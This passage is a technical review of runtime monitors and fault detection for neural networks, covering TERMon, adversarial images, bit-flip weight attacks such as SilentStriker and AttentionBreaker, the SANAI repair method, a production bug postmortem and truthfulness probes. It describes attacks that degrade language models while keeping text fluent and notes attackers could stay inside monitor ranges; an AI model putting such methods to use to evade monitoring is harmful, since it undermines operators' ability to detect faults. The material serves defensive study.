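These rates cover every altered image in the contrast row, including those the network classified correctly, but in the attack rows they cover only images that fooled the network.

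House numbers are hard to detect because the network gives them low confidence and high entropy, as it does for some difficult CIFAR-10 photographs. A bound wide enough to accept nearly all the difficult photographs also accepts most of the house numbers. Adding the mean activation of every convolutional channel, for 232 features in total, raised the Mahalanobis detector's detection rate only from 4.9% to 5.4%. Better features may still help, since Lee and colleagues' tuned detector caught nearly all the house numbers, although it used a larger network and allowed five times as many false alarms.

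Contrast is the exception because it acts directly on one feature, the standard deviation of the pixel values. Reducing an image's contrast to a fifth lowers this from 0.25 to 0.05. Random noise hardly changes it. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises it from 0.25 to √(0.25² + 0.1²), or 0.27, which is ordinary for a photograph. The tests covered 15 kinds of distortion at five strengths. At the greatest strength, the monitor flagged 15.3% of images with fog, 5.7% with changed brightness, 5.1% with impulse noise and 4.1% with snow. It flagged less than 2.3% for each of the remaining kinds.

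Input standard deviation alone caught 82.4% of the low-contrast images, more than all eight features together. This is because TERMon splits its 1% budget over 16 bounds, so each bound has to lie further out than it would with only one feature.

TERMon detects a small share of PGD attacks because it has a separate range for each class. In the earlier example, a feature has a normal range of 2 to 6 for cats and 4 to 9 for dogs. If an attacker alters a picture of a cat until the network classifies it as a dog, but the feature's value is still 3, the value lies outside the range for dogs and the monitor flags the image. With a single range of 2 to 9 for all classes, the monitor would accept it. Replacing the class ranges with single ones lowered detection of PGD attacks from 16.1% to 4.1%, but did not change detection of damaged weights, which push the features outside every class's range.

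The same advantage did not appear with FGSM. PGD's repeated steps may push the activations further from what is normal for the new class, but the experiments don't test this explanation. Both attacks changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, which leaves the mean and standard deviation of the image almost unchanged.

### A high AUROC with few detections

Output entropy detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.836, but it caught only 2.8% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. Both results can hold because a monitor uses a single threshold and the AUROC averages over all possible thresholds.

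An invented example gives almost the same pair of numbers. Suppose that 32.8% of clean photographs are difficult, with entropies spread exactly like those of the house numbers, and that the rest all have lower entropies. A random house number has a higher entropy than every easy photograph and beats a difficult one half the time, so the AUROC is

0.672 × 1 + 0.328 × 0.5 = 0.836

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor flags one clean photograph in 100, all of them from the difficult group, of which they make up about 3%. The house numbers have the same spread of entropies as the difficult photographs, so the same threshold flags only about 3% of them. The high AUROC comes from comparing the house numbers with easy photographs, which this threshold never flags.

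Detectors other than TERMon have the same problem. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested an ODIN detector on CIFAR-10 and house numbers. The detector had an AUROC of 0.899 but missed 51% of the house numbers at a false-positive rate of 5%. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which covers programs that learn by trial and error, reports that several detectors with a useful AUROC on some anomalies performed poorly at a fixed threshold.

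Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also recommend choosing one threshold without using the anomalies in the final test. TERMon follows this advice for its ranges, which come only from clean images. But Sateesan and Dushku chose its features and decision rule after seeing earlier versions fail on house numbers, low contrast and damaged weights. They don't describe a new set of anomalies for the final test, so the rates may be somewhat optimistic.

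### Two flags out of three

To catch lasting faults, TERMon raises an alarm when it has flagged at least two of the last three inferences. If each inference has an independent probability p of a flag, exactly two flags have a probability of 3p²(1 − p) and three have a probability of p³, so the probability of an alarm in one window of three is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

The last column of the table follows from the same assumption and gives the average wait for the first alarm.

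| State | p | Alarm in one window | Average wait, in inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound network, clean images | 0.0103 | 0.03% | About 4,800 |
| Sound network, only house numbers | 0.136 | 5% | About 36 |
| Weight damage with the lowest flag rate | 0.665 | 74% | About 3 |

The weight damage triggers an alarm within twelve inferences with a probability above 99%, because those inferences contain four separate windows. A complete switch to house-number images also triggers an alarm fairly soon, even though the monitor misses 86% of the individual images. An adversarial image can't trigger an alarm on its own, because it produces at most one flag.

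At 30 inferences a second, the two-of-three rule still produces about 22 false alarms an hour. Sateesan and Dushku calculate that a four-of-six rule would cause one false alarm in 9.2 million inferences, or about every three and a half days. It would have a 93.6% chance of detecting the same weight damage within twelve inferences, but would raise an alarm in only 0.4% of windows containing nothing but house numbers. Requiring at least six flags in 100 inferences would detect this shift in about 99.5% of windows, with false alarms in 0.06% of clean ones.

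These calculations assume that flags are independent, which is rarely true in a video stream. Suppose the overall false-positive rate stays at 1.03%, but each false flag has a 50% chance of being followed by another on the next frame. The probability of a false alarm in one window then rises about 25-fold, from 0.03% to about 0.8%. Dependence can also delay real alarms. In series 1, the monitor left a third of inferences unflagged after the weight damage. If those mostly showed certain kinds of object, a camera pointed at one of them might trigger no alarm for a long time.

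In other detectors, dependence can make false alarms rarer than intended. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) describes this for tests on overlapping windows, where the detector may also miss more real shifts than its developers realize. For control systems, *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) replaces the independence formula with long simulations of the healthy system at a range of thresholds. The equivalent for TERMon would be to run the alarm rule on hours of clean video in its original order. Sateesan and Dushku also call for a test on ordered clean data.

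In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a small network on activation statistics to recognize when a laser-based object detector had missed something on the road. Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. At a threshold that caught 95% of the failures, the false-positive rate fell from 81.8% to 75.9%, but a monitor that flags three quarters of the good frames is of little practical use. An error that lasts several frames gives the monitor more time to catch it, but the extra frames may not add much new evidence.

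### Random flips and NaN weights

TERMon's results cover one small network with random bit flips. Sateesan and Dushku leave two harder tests for later work: chosen flips, which can do harm without extreme weights, and an adaptive attack. Rahaman and colleagues tested their hardware counters on both. The adversarial images used to test TERMon came from an attacker who knew the network but not the monitor. As with the quantile monitor, an attacker who knew the ranges could try to stay inside them, and eight numbers seem fairly easy to control.

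With 8-bit floating-point (FP8) weights, the monitor flagged every inference in all five harmful versions. This result is less impressive than it looks, because each version had a weight that had turned into NaN, and a one-line check for NaN in the logits might well have caught all five. Each version had lost 73.8 points of accuracy, leaving about 10%, which is what a network would get by giving the same class to every image.

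The number format helps explain why only NaN did harm. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) gives the largest number in this format as 448, with no code for infinity, so a flip can't produce a weight as large as 10^38, as it can in FP32. NaN requires all seven bits other than the sign to be 1. A single flip can therefore produce it only in a weight that already has six of those bits set, and the smallest such weight is 1.875 in magnitude.

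One of the FP8 series is also hard to explain. The network lost 73.8 points after 100 flips, nothing after 200 and 73.8 points again after 500. The flips were supposed to accumulate, so for the network to recover at 200, one of the second hundred flips would have had to hit the NaN weight and turn it back into a number. If there was only one such weight among about 600,000, the chance is roughly 1 in 6,000. An error in the experiment or in the published table seems more likely.

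With 8-bit and 4-bit integer weights, even 500 random bit flips did almost no harm, so there were too few bad cases to test TERMon. This suggests that the network tolerates accidental faults in integer weights, but the experiments don't show whether TERMon would detect an attack on them.

### When to ignore a changed weight

Sateesan and Dushku see the low flag rate on harmless damage as an advantage. A satellite may have to stop work to reload its network, and doing so after every flipped bit would waste time if the predictions were still correct. Eight of their 18 damaged FP32 versions had lost essentially no accuracy. A complete check of the weights would have raised an alarm for all eight, while TERMon flagged them about as often as the undamaged network.

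The case for checking the weights instead starts from damage that is rare or hidden. Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021) argue in *HASHTAG* that such a check works whatever the attacker wants to achieve, even if the flips affect only certain chosen inputs. A behavioural monitor can't react until one of those inputs arrives, and it may miss the error even then. Series 3 also supports checking the weights, because the network had lost no accuracy after 200 flips but was useless after 500. A hash would have detected the first flip, so the operator would have known that something was wrong with the memory long before accuracy fell.

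*ObfusBFA* (2025) calls integrity checks during inference impractical for applications with strong real-time requirements, but Javaheripi and Koushanfar report an overhead below 1% of the running time, with no false alarms and every tested attack detected. However, they save time by hashing only the layers most vulnerable to bit flips an attacker would choose, and they didn't test random flips, so their result supports checking *every* weight less strongly than it first appears to. Some checks also ignore less important bits by design. One version in *SANAI* (2026) misses many flips in the lowest bits, which do little harm, but it also misses flips of the sign bit.

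The operator can avoid much of the conflict by separating the check from the response. The device could record a hash mismatch and reload the weights at the next convenient time, but stop at once if the behavioural monitor also raised an alarm. Sateesan and Dushku describe the two kinds of check as complementary.

### Which feature left its range

TERMon outputs a single flag, which doesn't indicate the cause. The circuit combines the results for all eight features before output, discarding information that might help identify it. Comparing the 160 bits in eight groups of 20 would show which features were out of range, probably with little extra hardware.

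The position of an abnormal feature in the network limits its possible causes. A damaged weight can't change the mean or standard deviation of the input image. As in the quantile monitor, a normal early layer followed by an abnormal later one suggests damage in between. Abnormal confidence or entropy is much less specific, since all three sources can affect the output.

Even the input features could mislead an operator, because TERMon selects the ranges by predicted class. Suppose a damaged network labels a dark photograph of a cat "airplane". The photograph's mean brightness may be normal for cats but too low for airplanes, so the monitor would report an abnormal input even though only the weights had changed. Checking the two input features against ranges for all classes together would avoid this mistake but would miss some adversarial images.

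Sateesan and Dushku did not test whether the pattern of features could identify the source. Geissler and colleagues' decision tree could identify memory faults and altered images, but it used quantiles and learned from labelled examples of each. Rahaman and colleagues also rank the layers by how far their activations shift, to find where the weights have changed. TERMon reads activations from only two layers, so at best it could narrow the damage down to a large part of the network. A useful first experiment would be to record the eight separate results for the damaged networks, distorted images and attacks that the study already has.

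## Language models that stay fluent when something has gone wrong

The classifiers in the earlier sections give one answer per input, chosen from a fixed list. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, turns the logits into probabilities with softmax, and usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation. A 200-token answer therefore involves 200 softmax distributions, none of which measures confidence in the whole answer.

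### Fluency, probability and truth

If x is the prompt and y_1 to y_T are the tokens of the answer, the model gives the whole answer a probability of

p(y | x) = Π_t p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers usually average over the tokens instead. The most common average is the perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)))

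A perplexity of 10 means the tokens had a typical probability (the geometric mean) of one in ten. Fluent text tends to have low perplexity because grammar and common phrasing make most tokens easy to predict.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, give "the capital of Australia is Sydney" as an example of a falsehood that a model can write as fluently as a fact. Suppose the sentence has seven tokens, the first six have a probability of 0.95 each, and the model has learned the common mistake, so it gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.9 and "Canberra" 0.05. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is then 0.94 for the false sentence and 0.62 for the true one. In a 100-token answer, swapping one city for the other would change the mean by only about 3%.

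A correct answer can have a low probability because the model could word it in several ways. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The answer is Canberra" all mean the same thing, but they split the probability, so each looks uncertain.

The probability a language model gives each token depends on the tokens before it, including any wrong ones. Suppose a problem asks for the price of 12 boxes at 15 dollars each, less 10%. The correct steps give 180 and then 162. If the model writes 190 in the first step, the natural next step is 171, and its tokens can all be highly probable because 171 is 190 less 10%. The token probabilities in the second step measure how well it fits the first, so they may not reveal the error.

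### A damaged model that still writes well

*SANAI* reports how much accuracy a language model can lose while its text stays fluent. The researchers reimplemented SilentStriker, a published attack that flips bits chosen to change a model's answers without spoiling its prose. They flipped 160 bits in each of four models with 8-bit weights and measured accuracy on 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%.

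| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70.0% | 37.0% | 10.89 | 12.30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 31.0% | 22.0% | 14.20 | 21.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.5% | 76.0% | 7.74 | 8.05 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 45.0% | 43.0% | 17.65 | 20.98 |

The attack cut the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with eight billion weights, by 33 percentage points but raised its perplexity by only 13%. The smallest Qwen model's perplexity rose more, by 19%, yet its accuracy fell by just 2 points, or ten questions. Perplexity is a poor guide to the harm. The 33-point drop was the largest of four results, and the attack had little effect on either Qwen model.

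The rise in perplexity from 10.89 to 12.30 would be hard to notice in live text, where perplexity varies with the subject. It would be obvious on a stored passage, because an intact model gives the same passage the same perplexity every time, apart from tiny numerical differences. The stored passage serves the same purpose as the stored test images described earlier.

A cruder attack, AttentionBreaker, brought the same Llama model down to 27.0% with only ten flips. But it raised the perplexity to 64,978, and the model produced nonsense, repeating tokens in a way any user would notice.

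The sample answers for SilentStriker are less alarming than the accuracy figure. The attacked model answered a question about the brightness of stars with a vague offer of help, and answered another with a general description of a supernova that didn't address the options. It correctly explained why the sky is blue. The bad answers seem vague or off-topic rather than confidently false, and part of the drop on MMLU may come from the model not choosing an option. The preprint is also unfinished and still has placeholders for AttentionBreaker's sample outputs.

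### Repairing the flipped bits

*SANAI* is mainly about a method for reversing such damage. An error-correcting code can detect errors, as a hash or checksum can, but it can also find the wrong bits. For example, a device might store four bits in a square, with 1 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 1 in the bottom row. It also stores whether each row and column has an odd or even sum. If the top-right bit flips to 1, the checks for the top row and the right column both fail. Only that bit is in both, so the device flips it back.

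SANAI uses a stronger code, from a family called BCH. For language models, it works as follows:

1. The developer estimates which layers would do the most harm if attacked, using the size of the weights and the gradient of the loss.
2. In those layers, the developer takes the top four bits of 12 weights at a time, which makes 48 bits, and computes 88 check bits from them.
3. The check bits go into the lowest bits of weights in less sensitive layers, so the model takes up no extra memory. A secret key determines how to read them and, in the defence against attacks, which 12 weights form a group.
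4. When the device loads the weights, it tests whether each group still fits its check bits. A mismatch raises an alarm, and the decoder then locates and reverses up to 12 wrong bits in that group.

The group size matters because these attacks mostly flip sign bits, which does the most damage to an 8-bit weight. A group of 12 weights has only 12 sign bits, so an attacker who flips only those can't cause more errors than the decoder can repair. With the method, Llama-3-8B-Instruct returned to 70.0% on MMLU after the SilentStriker attack. On the smallest Qwen model, the check raised no false alarms over about 12 million undamaged groups.

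The repair covers only the layers that the developer chose to protect. When AttentionBreaker flipped ten bits in one layer of the Llama model, protecting 10% or 20% of the weights left accuracy at 27.0% because the protected weights didn't include that layer. Protecting 30% included it, and accuracy returned to its normal 71.0% in that test. In the Qwen model, choosing layers by weight size alone missed the small layers that were attacked, and the model collapsed as if it had no protection.

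The claim that hiding the check bits has almost no effect on perplexity is harder to believe. Each protected weight needs 88/12, or about 7.3, check bits, so protecting 10%, 40% and 60% of a model would overwrite about 9%, 37% and 55% of its stored bits. Yet the smallest Qwen model has the same perplexity after repair, 17.65, at all three levels. Overwriting half of a model's bits should change its perplexity at least slightly, even if they are the least significant ones. In a separate test on DistilGPT-2, a small older model, hiding the check bits for a single layer raised perplexity by 0.04. The attack experiments may have tested the repair without including the effect of hiding the bits. If so, they would still support the repair itself, but not the claim that hiding the bits barely changes perplexity.

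The method treats all flips alike, and *SANAI* calls its fault model "cause-agnostic". But the repairs could still help distinguish an attack from an accident. All of AttentionBreaker's flips hit sign bits, whereas accidental flips should be spread evenly over the four protected bits. The chance of ten accidental flips all hitting sign bits is (1/4)^10, or about one in a million. *SANAI* doesn't test this idea, and an attacker could obscure the pattern by adding a few harmless flips elsewhere.

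### Sound weights on faulty servers

A language model can also go wrong when its weights are intact but the software that runs it is faulty. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that lowered the quality of answers from the company's Claude models in August and September 2025. These bugs count as model corruption, even though a hash of the weights would have matched throughout.

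The first bug, on 5 August, sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of requests until a routine change in load balancing on 29 August made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, a programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Even a small error rate can affect many people. If errors are independent and 0.8% of messages are misrouted, someone who sends 45 messages has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. In this case the errors were clustered because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got many bad answers while others noticed nothing.

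The second bug was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

The third fault was in the step that picks the next token. In December 2024, Anthropic had found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token, because some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit ones, and the two could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they fixed the precision problem. The workaround had also been masking a deeper fault in a fast approximate search for the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results at certain batch sizes.

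Dropping the best token can turn a good prediction into a confident error. Suppose the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90, "Sydney" 0.06 and "Melbourne" 0.04. Without "Canberra", the other two rescale to 0.6 and 0.4, so the software writes "Sydney" more often than not. The next tokens build on the wrong city, as in the arithmetic example.

Users began to complain in early August, but their reports looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic opened its investigation only late in the month. It gives several reasons why its checks missed the bugs:

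- Its evaluations were noisy and did not capture the problems that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.
- Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, which looked like random variation.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.
- The third bug came and went with unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

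A test can easily miss a bug of this size. Suppose a model gets 80% of test questions right without the bug, and the bug turns a right answer into a wrong one in half of the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8% of requests, accuracy falls by 0.4 percentage points. By the formula for window sizes given earlier, detecting that drop at three standard errors takes about 90,000 questions. If the bug affects 16% of requests, accuracy falls by 8 points, and 225 questions are enough. Even then, the test questions have to pass through the same routing as users' requests to detect the bug. Anthropic now plans to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

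Anthropic also added a test for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate search with an exact one. Its status record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that mitigations for all the identified causes were in place by 12 September and lists the incident as closed on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

Repeating the computation can expose transient faults in a classifier, but it is less useful here because random sampling changes the text anyway. An operator can instead check the sampling step statistically. If the most probable token has an average probability of 0.8 over 10,000 steps, a sound sampler should pick it about 8,000 times, with a standard deviation of at most 40. A bug that drops this token in 2% of steps would lower the count by about 160, which is four standard deviations. This check doesn't require correct answers to compare against, but it would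 miss the second bug, which distorted the probabilities before sampling.

### Probes and common misconceptions

A sound model on a sound server can still give a wrong answer, because its training text contained a misconception or because the prompt is misleading. Researchers have tried to detect such errors with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. A typical probe takes the activations h of one layer at the last token and computes

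score = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The developer fits w and b to examples with known labels.

Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. They compared the probes with three measures that use only the model's output. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether an answer is correct. Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token probabilities. Semantic entropy is the entropy over several sampled answers, grouped by meaning so that different phrasings of the same answer count together. The table gives the AUROC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

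| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

The output measures scored between 0.44 and 0.64, and the probes between 0.80 and 0.94. Cho and colleagues attribute the gap to the kind of question. When a question involves a misconception, the model confidently asserts the wrong answer, so any measure of its output reflects the mistaken belief.

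P(True) and a method based on activations performed about equally well on more ordinary questions. With Qwen2-7B, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 on three other data sets, covering science, common sense and factual claims, while the activation method scored 0.91 to 0.97. Reading the activations therefore helps most where the output is confidently wrong, and an operator whose users ask few questions that lead to such errors would gain little from it.

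The activation-based method in that comparison is simpler than a trained probe. It reduces the activations to a few dimensions and finds the mean for correct answers, μ_c, and for incorrect ones, μ_i. The score for an answer with reduced activations x is

exp(−‖x − μ_c‖) / (exp(−‖x − μ_c‖) + exp(−‖x − μ_i‖))

An answer at a distance of 2 from the correct mean and 3 from the incorrect mean scores 0.73. The score is similar to the class-mean distance that Lee and colleagues used for images, but it omits the covariance. On GPT-2, the method reached about 90% of its full-data AUROC with 25 labelled examples.

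However, the probes performed poorly under distribution shift. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on the three other data sets, depending on the model. On HaluEval, which has a different format, their AUROCs fell to between 0.18 and 0.47, although a method fitted to HaluEval reached 0.99. The activations contained the information, but in a different direction from the one the probe had learned. Training on several data sets at once raised the AUROC on a data set left out of training to between 0.73 and 0.91 for models tuned to follow instructions, but barely helped the smallest GPT-2.

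Cho and colleagues also tested the probes on supplied answers, and left testing on a model's own answers to later work. Operators need tests on the model's own answers, which are harder to run because someone has to judge whether each free-form answer is correct.

Confidence can be an unreliable signal. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker can alter a picture so that a model answering questions about it gives the same answer with different confidence.

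### Detecting an early error without predicting the result

Researchers can also use a probe to look for a mistake earlier in the text. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps, replaced a correct step with a wrong one, and let the model continue. The wrong steps added one to the result, multiplied it by ten, or used the wrong operation, unit or percentage.

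The researchers tested four models with between three and eight billion weights, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. In all five setups, a probe distinguished prompts containing a wrong step from correct ones with an AUROC above 0.98, while the best measure based on token probabilities reached between 0.57 and 0.69. The text itself gave almost no warning. Without extended reasoning, none of the models expressed any doubt in 258 outputs each. When asked for confidence scores, the models mostly gave values near the two ends of the scale, and answers with high scores were wrong about as often as answers with low ones.

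To test whether the probe had merely memorized what each kind of mistake looks like, Goel and colleagues trained it on four kinds and tested it on the fifth. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 whichever kind was left out, so the probe had learned something more general about wrong steps.

But the same probe could not predict whether the final answer would be wrong. A failure here was a problem that the model solved with the correct step and got wrong with the altered one. The probe's AUROC for failures was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is about chance. A probe can therefore detect an anomaly without detecting whether it leads to a wrong prediction. This is less surprising given that the researchers trained the probe to recognize the wrong step. Every prompt in the failure test contained one, so that training gave the probe little basis for ranking the prompts by outcome. Training a probe directly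 on failures would be a fairer test of whether the activations can predict them.

The number of failures was probably also small. The models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems without an inserted error, and the published percentages fit a test of 86 problems. Inserted errors could therefore have caused at most 27 failures per model, and probably caused far fewer. If the failure test used the same problems, its AUROC could easily be off by 0.1.

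Acting on the probe's warnings was no more reliable. In one experiment, the model rewrote the previous step whenever the probe flagged it. This reduced the share of prompts on which the probe fired from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve, and the method corrected only slightly more answers than it spoiled. Sampling several versions of the next step and keeping the one with the lowest probe score worked better. On Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected four answers and spoiled none, which is encouraging, though the numbers are small.

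### One wrong answer, five possible causes

None of the works in this section determines whether a language model's error came from corruption, distribution shift or an attack. Each experiment sets the cause in advance and measures how well a method detects or repairs it. Goel and colleagues suggest choosing a remedy by the type of arithmetic mistake, but they don't yet have a classifier for the types, and all the mistakes they study are in the prompt.

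Anthropic traced its errors to particular bugs, but this took engineers weeks. Some of that work could be routine if an operator kept a second server known to be sound. The table shows what three checks should find for each possible cause when a model answers "Sydney" to the question about Australia's capital. These expected results follow from how the checks work, but nobody has tested them as a method.

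| Cause of "Sydney" | Check of the weights | Its probability before sampling | Its probability on the sound server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped weights | Fails, if it covers the damaged layer | High | Low |
| Error in computing the probabilities | Passes | High | Low |
| Faulty sampling step | Passes | Low | Low |
| Misconception from training | Passes | High | High |
| False statement in the prompt | Passes | High | High |

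Asking the question again without the rest of the prompt should separate the last two causes. Even a sound sampler sometimes picks an improbable token, so the third row needs more than one example. If the false statement came from a web page the model had read, none of these checks would show whether somebody had planted it or made a mistake. The operator would have to find out who wrote the page.
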